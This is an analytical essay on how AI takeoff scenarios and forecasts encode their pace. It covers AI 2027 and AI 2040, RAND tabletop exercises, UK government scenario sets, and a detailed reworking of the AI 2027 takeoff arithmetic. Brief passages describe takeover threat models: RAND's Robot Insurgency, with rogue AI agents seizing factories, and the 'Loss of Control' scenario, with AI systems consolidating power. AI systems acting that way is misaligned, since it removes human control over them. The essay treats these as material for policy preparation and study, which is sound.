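A detailed story is also unlikely to be right as a whole, as Kokotajlo acknowledged to Collier. If each of the 15 entries up to October 2027 had an 80% chance of being broadly right, given that the earlier ones were, the chance of all 15 being broadly right would be less than 4%.

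AI 2027 describes what its authors knew was "one of many possible futures". They chose a single path to be concrete enough for people to say exactly where they disagreed, and to check years later who had been right. Working out the details also made them notice connections they had missed. Kokotajlo regards such stories as a complement to ordinary forecasts, and the AI Futures Project offered $2,500 for high-quality alternative scenarios. This defence of the method is reasonable, but a reader who wants to know how fast takeoff is likely to be still needs the forecast intervals.

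### How the authors have explained the date

When the team began writing, Kokotajlo thought there was a roughly even chance that events would move at least as fast as in the story, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained*. By publication, 2027 was the most likely year rather than the median. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the team's material to make it more engaging, announced the scenario on his blog with the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

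In July 2025, the AI Futures Project pushed back its median forecast for the superhuman coder by a year and a half. In November it added a note to the story's introduction saying that the authors didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive. Antena 3 reported a later update that put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* presented the change as a retreat. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project published a post to correct "common misunderstandings" about how its forecasts had changed.

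By August 2026, Kokotajlo's dates had moved earlier again. His median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, according to an interview summary by Rodriguez and Cox. These estimates cover different milestones and sometimes come from different forecasters, so they don't form a single consistent series, but they moved by years in both directions while the dates in the published story stayed the same.

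Changing one date in a month-by-month scenario means rechecking every later entry, whereas a forecaster can change a median without touching anything else. If the superhuman coder arrived in March 2029 instead of March 2027, a president two months into the job would have to deal with it, and OpenBrain's rivals would have had two more years to catch up.

### Slower chronicles

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario with a later date. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and superintelligence doesn't arrive until 2040. The team calls the scenario primarily a recommendation, but intends its account of what would follow from the agreement as a prediction.

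The time-steps in *AI 2040* are longer than those in *AI 2027*, at least near the start. The company SmarterX refers to its "2027 and 2028 chapters", while *AI 2027* gives 2027 a chapter a month. The technology still advances quickly. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) explain in announcing *AI 2040* that, without the agreement, AI research would become fully automated in 2030 and superintelligence would arrive the same year. The extra decade depends on governments acting before takeoff.

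In *AI 2027*, American and Chinese diplomats start thinking about a treaty in August 2027, when the progress multiplier has reached 25, and China's overtures lead nowhere. The negotiators in *AI 2040* have until 2029, but they still need the political will to use that time. Semafor's *View* compares the *AI 2040* plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders put aside politics, self-interest and greed. The extra time makes an agreement possible but not necessarily likely, and *AI 2040* doesn't claim to predict one.

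According to Timewell, 2030 was roughly Larsen's median forecast when the team started the new scenario, just as 2027 had once been Kokotajlo's. The team wanted to spread its scenarios across its range of uncertainty, but both dates are near the early end of that range. The scenarios also differ in what governments do, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of a three-year delay.

"The Plateau", one of the scenarios in the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, describes a future in which AI advances more slowly. A shortage of data limits progress, investors lose interest in ever-larger projects, and companies find that using AI requires customisation, security reviews and staff training. One entry runs from mid-2025 to early 2026, long enough for funding to run out or a company to retrain its staff. By 2027 in the scenario, developers have turned to smaller, cheaper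 models that run locally.

The Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios differently from *AI 2027*. It says its researchers began with a systematic method and then revised the drafts with outside experts. They also placed the scenarios on a chart with the speed of AI progress as one axis, so readers can see that the speed is an input.

To fit a slow takeoff into an essay, an author has to use longer time-steps and skip most of the months. *AI 2027* devotes an average of 480 words to each month of 2027. At that rate, a ten-year takeoff would need about 58,000 words, the length of a short novel.

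## Exercises and scenario sets that show a single moment

An author who doesn't want to narrate a ten-year takeoff at length can describe only the world at the end of it. This snapshot has no time-steps, but its author still chooses what AI can do at that moment and usually gives the moment a date. Anyone who knows what AI can do today can work out from those two choices how fast it must have advanced.

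### Films and photos

*An updated scenario typology* (van Notten, Rotmans and colleagues, 2003), which draws on about 70 scenario studies, compares chronicles, which it calls "chain" scenarios, to films and snapshots to photos. A film shows how the world reached its final state, while a photo shows only the final state and leaves the viewer to infer the rest. Many scenarios mix the two, and even a snapshot usually comes with a few sentences of background, which can contain a lot of history.

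The typology also sorts scenarios by how far ahead they look. Generally, long-term scenarios cover 25 years or more and short-term ones cover three to ten. A snapshot can be either, since it can describe next year or the next century.

Van Notten and colleagues repeat a warning from the futurist Peter Schwartz about scenarios in which conditions change but nobody responds. Schwartz meant scenarios that extend a trend in a straight line and ignore the resistance that often slows it. This mistake is easier to make in a snapshot. Anyone who writes a chronicle of five years of rapid progress has to decide at some point what parliaments, trade unions and rival companies did about it. In a snapshot, all of that happened earlier, so the writer can add a powerful AI to today's world and leave everything else unchanged.

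### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND developed its "Day After" method in the 1990s for exercises about nuclear weapons and later used it for cyberattacks. Players enter after a crisis has begun and decide what the government should do next. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how RAND adapted the method to AGI.

Usually, 10 to 16 people act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the group of cabinet members and senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. In the first turn, an expert briefs the group on the crisis and answers questions. The players then discuss possible responses that their fictional staffs have prepared, and recommend one to the president. In the second turn, the expert returns with an update, which is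 usually bad news, and the players decide again. Finally, the facilitator invites them to reconsider their first decisions. The exercise takes two hours, and players don't have to prepare.

Because the format is so light, RAND can repeat it often. Girven, a member of the RAND team, reports 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page now cites hundreds of simulations. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions using the method in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing criminals who had exploited a government-backed AI model.

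Discussion in a Day After exercise runs in roughly real time, whereas half an hour of play in a turn-based campaign game can stand for two years. The crisis may advance by a week between the exercise's two meetings, but no agency can recruit staff in that time, and Congress is unlikely to pass a budget. Players can recommend slow reforms, but they never see whether they work.

RAND sets the exercises 12 to 18 months after the day of play, which is sooner than even the short-term scenarios in van Notten and colleagues' typology. Smith and colleagues say they wanted to explore what a crisis might look like soon because AI is improving so quickly. They tell players to assume that technology and geopolitics have changed little, except where the scenario specifies otherwise. This leaves much less to explain in a two-hour session. It also means that governments in the exercise have done little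 to prepare for the crisis, though real governments might do more in 18 months.

The designers do this because they doubt that the American government can deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance, since the effects could be very large but nobody knows what form they will take. They think policy is more likely to develop through crises, so they want officials to practise for some. Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's analysts record the questions players tried to answer, the capabilities they wished the government had, and the plans they wished somebody had already written.

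An exercise can serve this purpose even if its date is wrong. A hospital that rehearses for a train crash can discover that its radios don't work and justify replacing them without a forecast of the next crash.

### Two Moonshots

The first scenario RAND published opens with a report from American intelligence agencies that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to pursue a US$200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, the players learn that a leading American AI company has crossed a performance threshold that it claims represents AGI, and wants direct government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the scenario.

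The players wanted the government to understand frontier AI at home and abroad much better, and to build a framework for working with the companies that develop it. Many advocated investing capital and relaxing energy regulations to remove bottlenecks for American companies. They also suggested giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

Players who worried most about falling behind China recommended slowing its progress or speeding up America's, while those who worried more about AGI safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Their recommendations depended largely on whether they thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting lead. Those who did wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures.

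Predd and colleagues also found that recommendations depended on how much time players thought they had to act. This is a useful finding about officials, but RAND had largely set that time itself by writing "within 12 months" into the briefing. If the briefing had said "within ten years", China would have been spending an average of US$20 billion a year, and the committee could have asked for a study, sent proposals to Congress and met again after the next election, with no need to bypass normal procedures.

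The players were free to doubt the deadline. They discussed whether the technical claims behind it were true, and a sceptic could argue that no amount of money would produce AGI in a year. That position is harder to defend after the second turn's update, in which an American company claims to have AGI already. The sceptic can dispute the company's definition or its tests, but can't wait a few years to see who was right, as people can in reality.

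Some of the players' advice also fits a longer timetable than the one in the briefing. Few power stations begun after the meeting would be running 12 months later, even with looser regulations. The advice makes more sense if the Chinese programme falls behind schedule, or if the countries keep competing after one of them has AGI. Adding a third meeting, set two years later, could show what players would do once the power stations were ready.

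### Robot Insurgency and Viral Uplift

In the second published scenario, Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack on self-driving cars, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that the attackers were AI agents acting on their own, which have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking control of factories.

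The players in all four runs most wanted to know who had attacked. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent China from moving against Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. The government could hardly do both, so many players wanted it to become much better at tracing such attacks. They also asked for sturdier infrastructure and a detailed plan, written in advance, for finding and shutting down compromised systems.

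The finding about attribution doesn't depend much on the pace of AI. If the same attack happened in 2036, officials would still have to know who was behind it before choosing between confronting China and cooperating with it. The players' complaint that the government lacked the means to respond does depend on the pace, because RAND had told them to assume that the country's vulnerabilities were comparable to today's. That assumption is reasonable for a crisis 18 months away but much less so for one ten years away.

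These results also come from a small group. Smith and colleagues report that 50 people took part, of whom 17 were current or former government principals or staff, and 11 of those 17 played in the same run. Most of the others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, who may know more about AI than the average cabinet secretary but have less experience of making decisions under pressure.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later RAND scenario with a larger group, 119 participants across ten exercises. In the scenario, someone has accidentally released a virus designed with AI and caused a pandemic, and several governments and other groups are racing to acquire similar weapons. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which would have had to be in place before the scenario starts.

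Slow changes therefore appear in these exercises as advice to today's government. In some runs, the facilitator asks the players to work backwards from the crisis and consider what might have prevented it. They can list the laws and equipment they wish they had, but the exercise can't test whether a government would have had time to get them.

### Scenario sets with a fixed end year

Government departments often need several comparable futures to test a policy against. The simplest way to make them comparable is to give them all the same end year. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) sorts five scenarios by how AI capabilities have developed by 2030.

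| Progress by 2030 | What AI can do in 2030 | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Has slowed | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Slow Burn, Open Frontier |
| Has continued | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks and outperforms them in some fields | Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy |
| Has taken off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Take-Off |

Each scenario has a narrative, but the office concentrates on outcomes in 2030 because an account of individual AI models would soon be out of date. It also leaves out any new British government policy so that departments can add their own and see what difference it makes. It gives no probabilities and describes the scenarios as tools, not predictions.

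In this set, the pace is an input. The authors chose three speeds so that a department could check whether its plans would work at each one.

The Government Office for Science developed the scenarios in its earlier *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* in 2023, published them in 2025, and replaced them in June 2026 with a set that also ends in 2030. The earlier scenarios covered seven years from the end of 2023, while the new ones cover four and a half from their release.

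Whether this makes the implied pace faster depends on how far AI had come in the meantime. Suppose both sets ended at the same capability, 100 steps beyond the AI of 2023. The first set would imply an average of about 14 steps a year. If AI had covered 25 steps by June 2026, it would have to cover the remaining 75 at nearly 17 a year. If it had covered 50, about 11 a year would be enough, which is slower than the first set implied.

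The starting point for the scenarios has moved. The Government Office for Science cites estimates from METR, which tests AI systems, that the length of software tasks leading models can complete about half the time rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. The office cautions that this doesn't mean AI can work alone for that long on other kinds of task. Still, a scenario in which AI progress slows from 2026 starts from systems that would have seemed very advanced to the experts who helped write the first set.

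RAND's date for Robot Insurgency is a rolling one, so if RAND ran the exercise every year with the same instructions, the crisis would always be 12 to 18 months away. The exercise would never go out of date, but nobody could show that its date had been wrong, whereas a scenario set in 2030 will be easy to compare with the world in 2030.

### What the end year leaves out

If AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks by December 2030, progress could then stop, or it could continue, with AI outperforming experts at almost everything by December 2032. A scenario that ends in 2030 would look the same in either case, and both futures would belong in the middle row of the table.

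The difference would matter to an education minister deciding how many accountants to train. A student who starts a three-year degree in autumn 2029 graduates in summer 2032. By then, the profession has had time to adjust to AI in the first future, but in the second, employers may be about to stop hiring accountants altogether. The minister could test the policy against every scenario for 2030 and still miss this unless somebody asked what happens next. The Government Office for Science warns that the real future could move from one scenario into another, but it leaves readers to imagine the later years.

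The cut-off year also affects how likely a takeoff looks. Suppose a forecaster gives it a 20% chance by the end of 2030 and a 45% chance by the end of 2032. In a set that ends in 2030, a takeoff would be an unlikely case that the authors might include for completeness. If the set ended two years later, a takeoff would be almost as likely as not on the same forecast, and a department that planned only for gradual progress would look careless.

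The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios are chronicles with several possible endings and no common end year. The slower scenarios finish earlier. Both endings of "The Plateau" stop in 2029 in the texts that Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) published in *Advanced AI*. One of them, "A Bright Winter", begins when the leading company's largest training run brings only modest gains. Investors flee, but by 2029 they have started to return, and AI is cheap, widespread and "just another tool". If their money led to a breakthrough in 2032, the slowdown would have lasted only a few years rather than a decade, but the scenario ends too soon to show this.

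A faster ending, "Loss of Control", runs until 2032. In 2031 and 2032, according to the Centre for Future Generations, the computing power used for training grows faster than its earlier trend because AI systems are trying to consolidate their power. With a 2030 cut-off, the authors would have had to leave out those two years or move their events earlier.

The Centre also graphed training compute for each scenario. It chose the growth rates to match the narratives, so the graphs make the pace look more like a result than it is. The Centre calls the results quantitative descriptions of the stories. Initial growth rates range from 2.5 times a year in The Plateau to 3.5 times a year in the takeoff scenario. At constant rates, the largest training run would grow about 98-fold in five years in The Plateau and about 525-fold in the takeoff scenario, but the Centre also makes growth slow down over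 time, more sharply in the slower scenarios.

### The average speed of a distant future

A scenario that describes a single future year still implies a pace of technological progress, and changing only the date can change that pace greatly. Suppose that AI can do a tenth of all office work in 2026, and a scenario describes a world in 2050 where it can do all of it. The remaining 90 percentage points take 24 years, an average of 3.75 points a year. If the same scenario were set in 2030, the average would be 22.5 points a year, six times as fast.

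Readers may also assume that the average describes each year along the way. But AI could reach the same point in 2050 in very different ways:

| | Steady progress | Late takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Share of office work AI can do in 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| In 2038 | 55% | about 15% |
| In 2048 | about 93% | 20% |
| In 2050 | 100% | 100% |
| Fastest pace | 3.75 points a year | 40 points a year |

With steady progress, a British government would have several parliaments in which to change taxes, schools and pensions. In the late takeoff, it would doubt the predictions for 22 years and then have only two years to make all the changes. The same snapshot of 2050 could fit both worlds, although people in the second would probably be much less prepared. An author could show the difference through details, such as whether unemployed accountants lost their jobs last year or 20 years ago.

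### Scenarios without dates

Some scenario sets also leave out the date. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (July 2025) introduced eight scenarios about the effects of AGI on world politics. In one of them, "Cold War 2", many groups develop AGI, and America's rivals, especially China, gain power. The scenarios are about who would benefit if AGI emerged, and a reader can consider that without deciding whether it will emerge in 2028 or 2048.

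An undated scenario doesn't specify an average speed, but the countries and governments in it can still suggest one. If China and the United States are the main rivals and their governments resemble today's, most readers will imagine the near future and would find the same rivalry less convincing in 2090. An author who wants the scenario to apply at any date would have to say which parts depend on the politics of the 2020s.

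The Centre for Future Generations also began without dates. Its researchers chose nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster. The answers can be combined in 512 ways, each describing a state of the world but not when or how quickly it came about. The researchers discarded combinations that seemed implausible or less useful to policymakers, and grouped the rest into about ten stories.

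The researchers had considered including a question about takeoff speed: whether a developer had gone from automating half of AI research to superintelligence in less than a month. They dropped it from the final nine because they thought takeoff speed mainly affected the chance that an AI's goals would differ from its developer's. They set the pace of each scenario later, when they drafted the stories year by year and had to decide what would happen in 2027.

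## How the AI 2027 takeoff forecast turns a century of research into a year

The AI Futures Project published a takeoff forecast with *AI 2027*. In it, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long human researchers would take to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence, and how much faster AI would do the same research. Their median estimates come to 118 years of human work, which AI would finish in under a year.

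The AI 2027 takeoff forecast chooses milestones and estimates how many years humans alone would need to get from each one to the next. It then estimates the progress multiplier at each milestone and assumes the multiplier rises smoothly between milestones. Finally, it runs the calculation many times in a simulation, with a different number of human-only years each time, to get a range of dates.

The story's speed didn't come directly from this simulation. In Filan's *50* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland says the forecast influenced the spacing of the story's milestones but otherwise mainly explained the authors' reasoning.

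### The milestones

The forecast starts in March 2027 with a superhuman coder. To meet the definition, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. In the case Kokotajlo and Lifland consider most likely, people still decide which experiments to run.

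A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for the whole job of AI research, including choosing experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland's colleagues expected that in 2027 the leading company would have the computing power of about ten million Nvidia H100 chips. With 5% of that, the company could run 200,000 copies of the AI, which would do the work of 50,000 top researchers each working at 30 times normal speed.

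A superintelligent AI researcher's lead over the company's best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one, measured in doublings. If the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's (two doublings), the AI's work is worth 16 times the best researcher's (four doublings). Superintelligence, the last milestone, has a similar lead over the best professionals at every cognitive task.

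### Human-only years and the multiplier

To define human-only years, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine that a company has built a superhuman coder but its researchers can't use it to speed up their work. The company also can't hire more researchers, add chips, or train a new system with more computing power than it used to train the coder. The human-only years are the time these researchers would need to build a superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland repeat the thought experiment at each later milestone.

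The progress multiplier compares two versions of the leading AI project. Staff in one version use AI to speed up their research, while staff in the other don't. Neither version may add much computing power. If the staff with AI improve their software as much in one week as the others do in five, the multiplier is 5. "Software" here means the algorithms and data that turn computing power into capable AI.

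The definition needs some further rules. Staff who can't use AI for help may still run experiments on AI models, since otherwise they would have nothing to study. They may also use AI for fixed parts of the training process, such as generating data. The size of the human staff follows the company's past growth, as if automation had never happened, so that a company can't raise its multiplier by laying off researchers.

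A multiplier of 10 means that a team does research ten times as fast as an unaided team would at the same stage. Software doesn't necessarily improve ten times as fast as it did last year, because research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. If the next improvement takes five times as much work as the last one, a team with a multiplier of 10 will make it only twice as fast as an unaided team made the last one. Lifland tells Filan that dividing human-only years by the multiplier is valid because both refer to the same stage of research. The human-only years already include the growing difficulty.

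The multiplier is also much smaller than the increase in research labour. A company with superhuman AI researchers has 30 times as many researchers, each working 30 times as fast, so it has 900 times as much labour, but Kokotajlo and Lifland give it a multiplier of only 25. The multiplier is smaller because the researchers share the same chips, and an experiment that needs a week on those chips takes a week however quickly the researchers think.

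### The arithmetic

The table shows the forecast's median estimates, with 80% intervals for the human-only years. The last column is a check by hand using a formula explained below.

| Gap | Human-only years | Multiplier at start and end | Simulated median | By formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 (1.5 to 10), with a separate 15% chance of 0 | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years | 0.40 years |
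| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years | 0.30 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |

Because AI keeps improving during the research, Kokotajlo and Lifland make the multiplier rise exponentially from 5, so that each equal step of progress raises it by the same percentage. Halfway to the superhuman AI researcher, it has reached about 11. The first two human-only years of work therefore take 3.3 months, and the other two take a month and a half. If the multiplier stayed at 5, all four years of work would take 9.6 months.

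Suppose a gap contains *H* human-only years and the multiplier rises from *a* to *b*. After a fraction *x* of the work, the multiplier is *a*(*b*/*a*)ˣ. Dividing each small piece of work by the multiplier at that point, and adding up the results, gives the length of the gap in calendar years:

*T* = *H* × (1/*a* − 1/*b*) ÷ ln(*b*/*a*)

The gap between the coder and the researcher takes 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) ÷ ln 5, or 0.40 years. The three gaps together take 0.85 years, or about ten months.

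The formula assumes the multiplier rises with the amount of work done. If it rose exponentially with calendar time instead, the two later gaps would take 0.19 and 0.11 years, which is further from the simulated results.

The formula and the simulation differ only on the gap between the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher, which is 0.40 years in the formula and 0.3 in the simulation. The simulation's gap is shorter because Kokotajlo and Lifland think there is a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman AI researcher, and in those runs the gap is zero. The overall median run is therefore faster than the median of the other 85%, with about 3.4 human-only years of work instead of four. At the same multipliers, that takes 0.34 years, which rounds to 0.3.

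Adding up the medians for each gap would put superintelligence in January 2028. The simulation's median date is April 2028 because long delays in single gaps pull the overall median later.

Small details of the interpolation can matter a lot when the multiplier is low. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicts when the superhuman coder will arrive, using a multiplier that starts only slightly above 1. Because a multiplier of 1 means AI gives no help, Lifland and Jurkovic meant to interpolate only the part above 1, but in December 2025 they reported that their code had interpolated the whole number. In their example, the multiplier rises from 1.1 to 8.5 and should be 1.87 halfway through, but the code made it 3.06. The error changed the model's median date by about nine months. After the superhuman coder arrives, the choice of method hardly matters, since interpolating only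 the part above 1 would lengthen the gap between the coder and the researcher by about three days.

### Where the human-only years come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated the work needed to get from the coder to the researcher by considering what the coder might lack. They gave a 15% chance that it would lack nothing, partly because people are bad at guessing which skills will be difficult for AI. They gave a 25% chance that it would need new training tasks, which human engineers could build in about two years and which would take no more computing power than the old ones.

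The forecasters thought it slightly more likely, at 30%, that the new tasks would need much more computing power. The AI might have to practise running large research projects, for example, and engineers would first have to make training more efficient, which would take about five years. The remaining 30% covers a scientific obstacle, such as an AI that needs too many examples to learn from. They also allowed about five years for this, because AI researchers have overcome similar obstacles in years rather than decades. Combining the cases gave a median of four years if there is a gap at all.

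The AI 2027 takeoff forecast calculates the 19 years to the superintelligent AI researcher from two other guesses. The first is that people would have done the equivalent of about ten years of research at the 2025 rate by the time AI matches the company's median researcher. The second is that it would take another five years of research at that rate for AI to match the best researcher, with the speed and numbers of a superhuman AI researcher. Total research would then have grown from ten years to 15, a factor of 1.5.

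The AI 2027 takeoff forecast assumes that the same proportional growth in total research always brings the same proportional improvement in AI. A superintelligent AI researcher requires twice as much improvement, counted in doublings, so total research has to grow by a factor of 1.5 two more times. That takes it from 15 years to almost 34, an increase of about 19 years.

The result depends heavily on the five-year guess. If matching the best researcher took ten years instead, total research would double from ten to 20. It would then have to double twice more, to 80, which would take 60 human-only years. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for this guess runs from one year to 25. The same calculation gives 2.3 years and 394 years for those endpoints, close to the table's interval of 2.3 to 380.

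Kokotajlo and Lifland used the same method for the last gap, from a superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence. They estimated that it would take about one and a half times as much improvement as the previous gap, partly to overtake the best people in the whole field and not just in one company, and partly to extend the AI's abilities to every other kind of cognitive work. With median inputs, the calculation gives about 80 human-only years, and the simulation's median is 95. The interval reaches a million years because a pessimistic guess about one gap also makes the next one longer. They say this upper end is probably too high, though they find it conceivable that software progress would slow dramatically if nobody could add computing power.

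Lifland tells Filan that the human-only years are probably the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask about them. A company could test a multiplier by giving AI to some teams and not others, but nobody can measure how much researchers would achieve in 95 years with 2027 chips. A survey would have to ask researchers to imagine it.

### Where the multipliers come from

By Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate, a superhuman coder would make the coding part of research about 100 times as fast. Researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish and decide what to try next. To estimate the effect on research as a whole, the two forecasters listed the ways in which almost instant coding could help:

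| Effect | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Concentrating the company's chips on its most urgent project | 1.5 to 3 times |
| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Wasting less computing power on bugs and failed runs | 1.2 to 2 times |
| Running more informative experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 times |
| Losing the variety of a human team | 0.8 to 1 times |

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast multiplies these numbers to get 5.8, then settles on 5. All the estimates in the table are the forecast's own. It calls the result "just a guess" and says the true number could be substantially higher or lower.

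The AI 2027 takeoff forecast uses three methods to estimate the multiplier for the superhuman AI researcher. One extends the list above with further effects, such as better research decisions because many more AIs are thinking about them. This method gives a multiplier of 417, which the forecast sets aside because it "feels too high". The forecast acknowledges that this also casts some doubt on the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5, which came from the same approach. But the coder's list leaves out any help the coder might give with choosing experiments, which would make 5 too low.

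Another method is to imagine the company's existing staff all working 30 times as fast, which leaves each researcher with a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of work. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked AI safety researchers on Slack how fast they could work with a tenth of their computing power. The median answer from six respondents was 60% of their current speed.

They lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading AI companies, who probably depend more on computing power. An informal Twitter poll with 185 responses gave them some reason to do so, because its respondents expected to gain more from extra computing power than the Slack group did, which suggests that they needed it more. Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolated from the 40% and calculated that, with a thirtieth of the computing power, research would run at 22% of the speed it would have with enough chips. Multiplying 30 by 22%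 gave them a multiplier of about 7.

They made a small mistake here. Their formula gives 26%, which would have raised the multiplier to nearly 8. Lowering the poll result mattered far more, since at 60% the multiplier would have been about 14.

They then made three adjustments. Besides being faster, the company's researchers would be 30 times as numerous, which they estimated would triple the speed. Every AI would be as good as the company's best researcher, which they thought would multiply the speed by another 2.5. But the AIs would mostly be copies of one another and might share blind spots, which would roughly halve the speed. The result was a 26-fold speedup.

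The 2.5 comes from Kokotajlo and Lifland's survey of eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. They had expected about 4, but the median answer was 6.25. A real company has a mixture of researchers, so they assumed that it was already halfway between these two cases and took the square root, which is 2.5.

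The third method uses interviews from March 2024, which appear in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). The interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee and worked 30 times as fast, while computing power kept growing at its recent rate. The researchers estimated how much faster AI would improve.

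Their answers varied widely. One expected 60 years of progress in three years, a 20-fold speed-up. Another expected three years of progress to take two years, a 1.5-fold speed-up. They also disagreed about whether the speed-up would last. One thought the first three years of progress would take less than four months, but that ten years of progress would still take three or four years. Most named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint.

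Kokotajlo and Lifland summarised these answers as a speed-up of about 5. They doubled it because the interviews were about AI progress as a whole, and about half of that comes from computing power, which wouldn't speed up. For example, if software improved ten times as fast while computing power grew at its normal rate, overall progress would be 5.5 times as fast. They then multiplied by 2.5, because the AIs would all be as good as the best researcher, and got 24.

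They were surprised that two methods gave similar answers, 26 and 24, and chose 25. But both answers include the same factor of 2.5 from the same eight people. If that factor were 1.25, the bottom of their own range for it, the methods would give 13 and 12 and would still agree. The interviews also covered only five researchers, who were probably unrepresentative. Forethought says the interviewers found all five through their own professional networks, and that the interviews best represent the views of researchers who expect fairly quick progress.

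The two highest multipliers are calculated from the 25. For the superintelligent AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland considered only research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and learn from the results. Their friends' median answer was that research would go 3.25 times as fast if everyone had the best researcher's taste rather than the median researcher's. A superintelligent AI researcher is two of these median-to-best gaps above the best human, and 3.25 squared is about 10, so they multiplied 25 by 10 to get 250.

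The AI 2027 takeoff forecast treats the last step as somewhat larger. The same reasoning would have multiplied 250 by about 18, but the forecast lowers this to 8 on the expectation that improvements would become harder, which gives 2,000. No survey asked about AI this far beyond people. The two highest multipliers rest on the assumption that the differences between good and excellent researchers continue well above the human range.

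### Changing the inputs

The formula shows how much each estimate matters. In the table below, all the other inputs stay at the published medians.

| Change | Multipliers at the four milestones | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 25, 250, 2,000 | 10 months |
| The multiplier rises only when AI reaches a milestone | 5, 25, 250, 2,000 | 1.9 years |
| All multipliers are a fifth as high | 1, 5, 50, 400 | 4.3 years |
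| The multiplier stays at 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 23.6 years |
| The multiplier stops rising at 25 | 5, 25, 25, 25 | 5 years |
| The multiplier stops rising at 250 | 5, 25, 250, 250 | 1.1 years |
| The rejected estimate of 417 replaces 25 | 5, 417, 4,170, 33,360 | 2.5 months |
| Getting from the median to the best researcher takes ten human-only years instead of five | 5, 25, 250, 2,000 | 2.3 years |

Dividing every multiplier by five makes takeoff five times as long, but the superhuman coder then gives no help when it first arrives, despite its 30-fold speed and numbers. Few sceptics would go that far. Someone who thinks computing power will hold back research, however good the researchers are, could more easily defend keeping the multiplier at 5 throughout. Takeoff then lasts almost 24 years, including 19 between the superintelligent AI researcher and superintelligence.

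The multiplier's peak hardly affects how long takeoff lasts. Kokotajlo and Lifland say the story would be basically the same if the multiplier levelled off at 1,000. With that limit, the formula gives a takeoff of 11 months instead of ten. Even levelling off at 250 adds less than three months.

It matters much more whether the multiplier can rise far above 25. If it can't, takeoff lasts about five years. The reason to expect a rise is that AI could develop better research taste. Once AI has automated all the labour, working faster can't get much more out of the same chips, but choosing better experiments might.

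Kokotajlo and Lifland think the best possible AI could be at least 1,000 times better than people at this. They cite the large gap their friends reported between median and top researchers, and the high salaries companies pay the best ones. They see no sign that the advantage of being better shrinks near the top of the human range. This is evidence that AI could surpass the best human to some degree, but it is much weaker evidence for a factor of 1,000.

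The simulation leaves out most of this uncertainty. It draws the human-only years from wide ranges but uses the same four multipliers in every run, which Kokotajlo and Lifland list among its limitations. Their second method for estimating the superhuman AI researcher's multiplier gave a 90% interval of 8 to 139. If the two higher multipliers changed in proportion, takeoff would last about two years with a multiplier of 8 and less than four months with a multiplier of 139. Their estimates therefore imply an even wider range of dates than the published one.

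Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch for estimates. Three of them considered the gap between the superhuman and superintelligent AI researchers. Together, they expected 11.5 human-only years of work, much less than Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19, but thought AI would need a year to do it rather than 0.3 years. Dividing one median by the other is only a rough guide, but it implies an average speed-up of about 12 for the FutureSearch forecasters and more than 60 for Kokotajlo and Lifland. The forecasters seem to have expected a slower takeoff because they thought AI would speed up research less, even though they thought there was less research to do.

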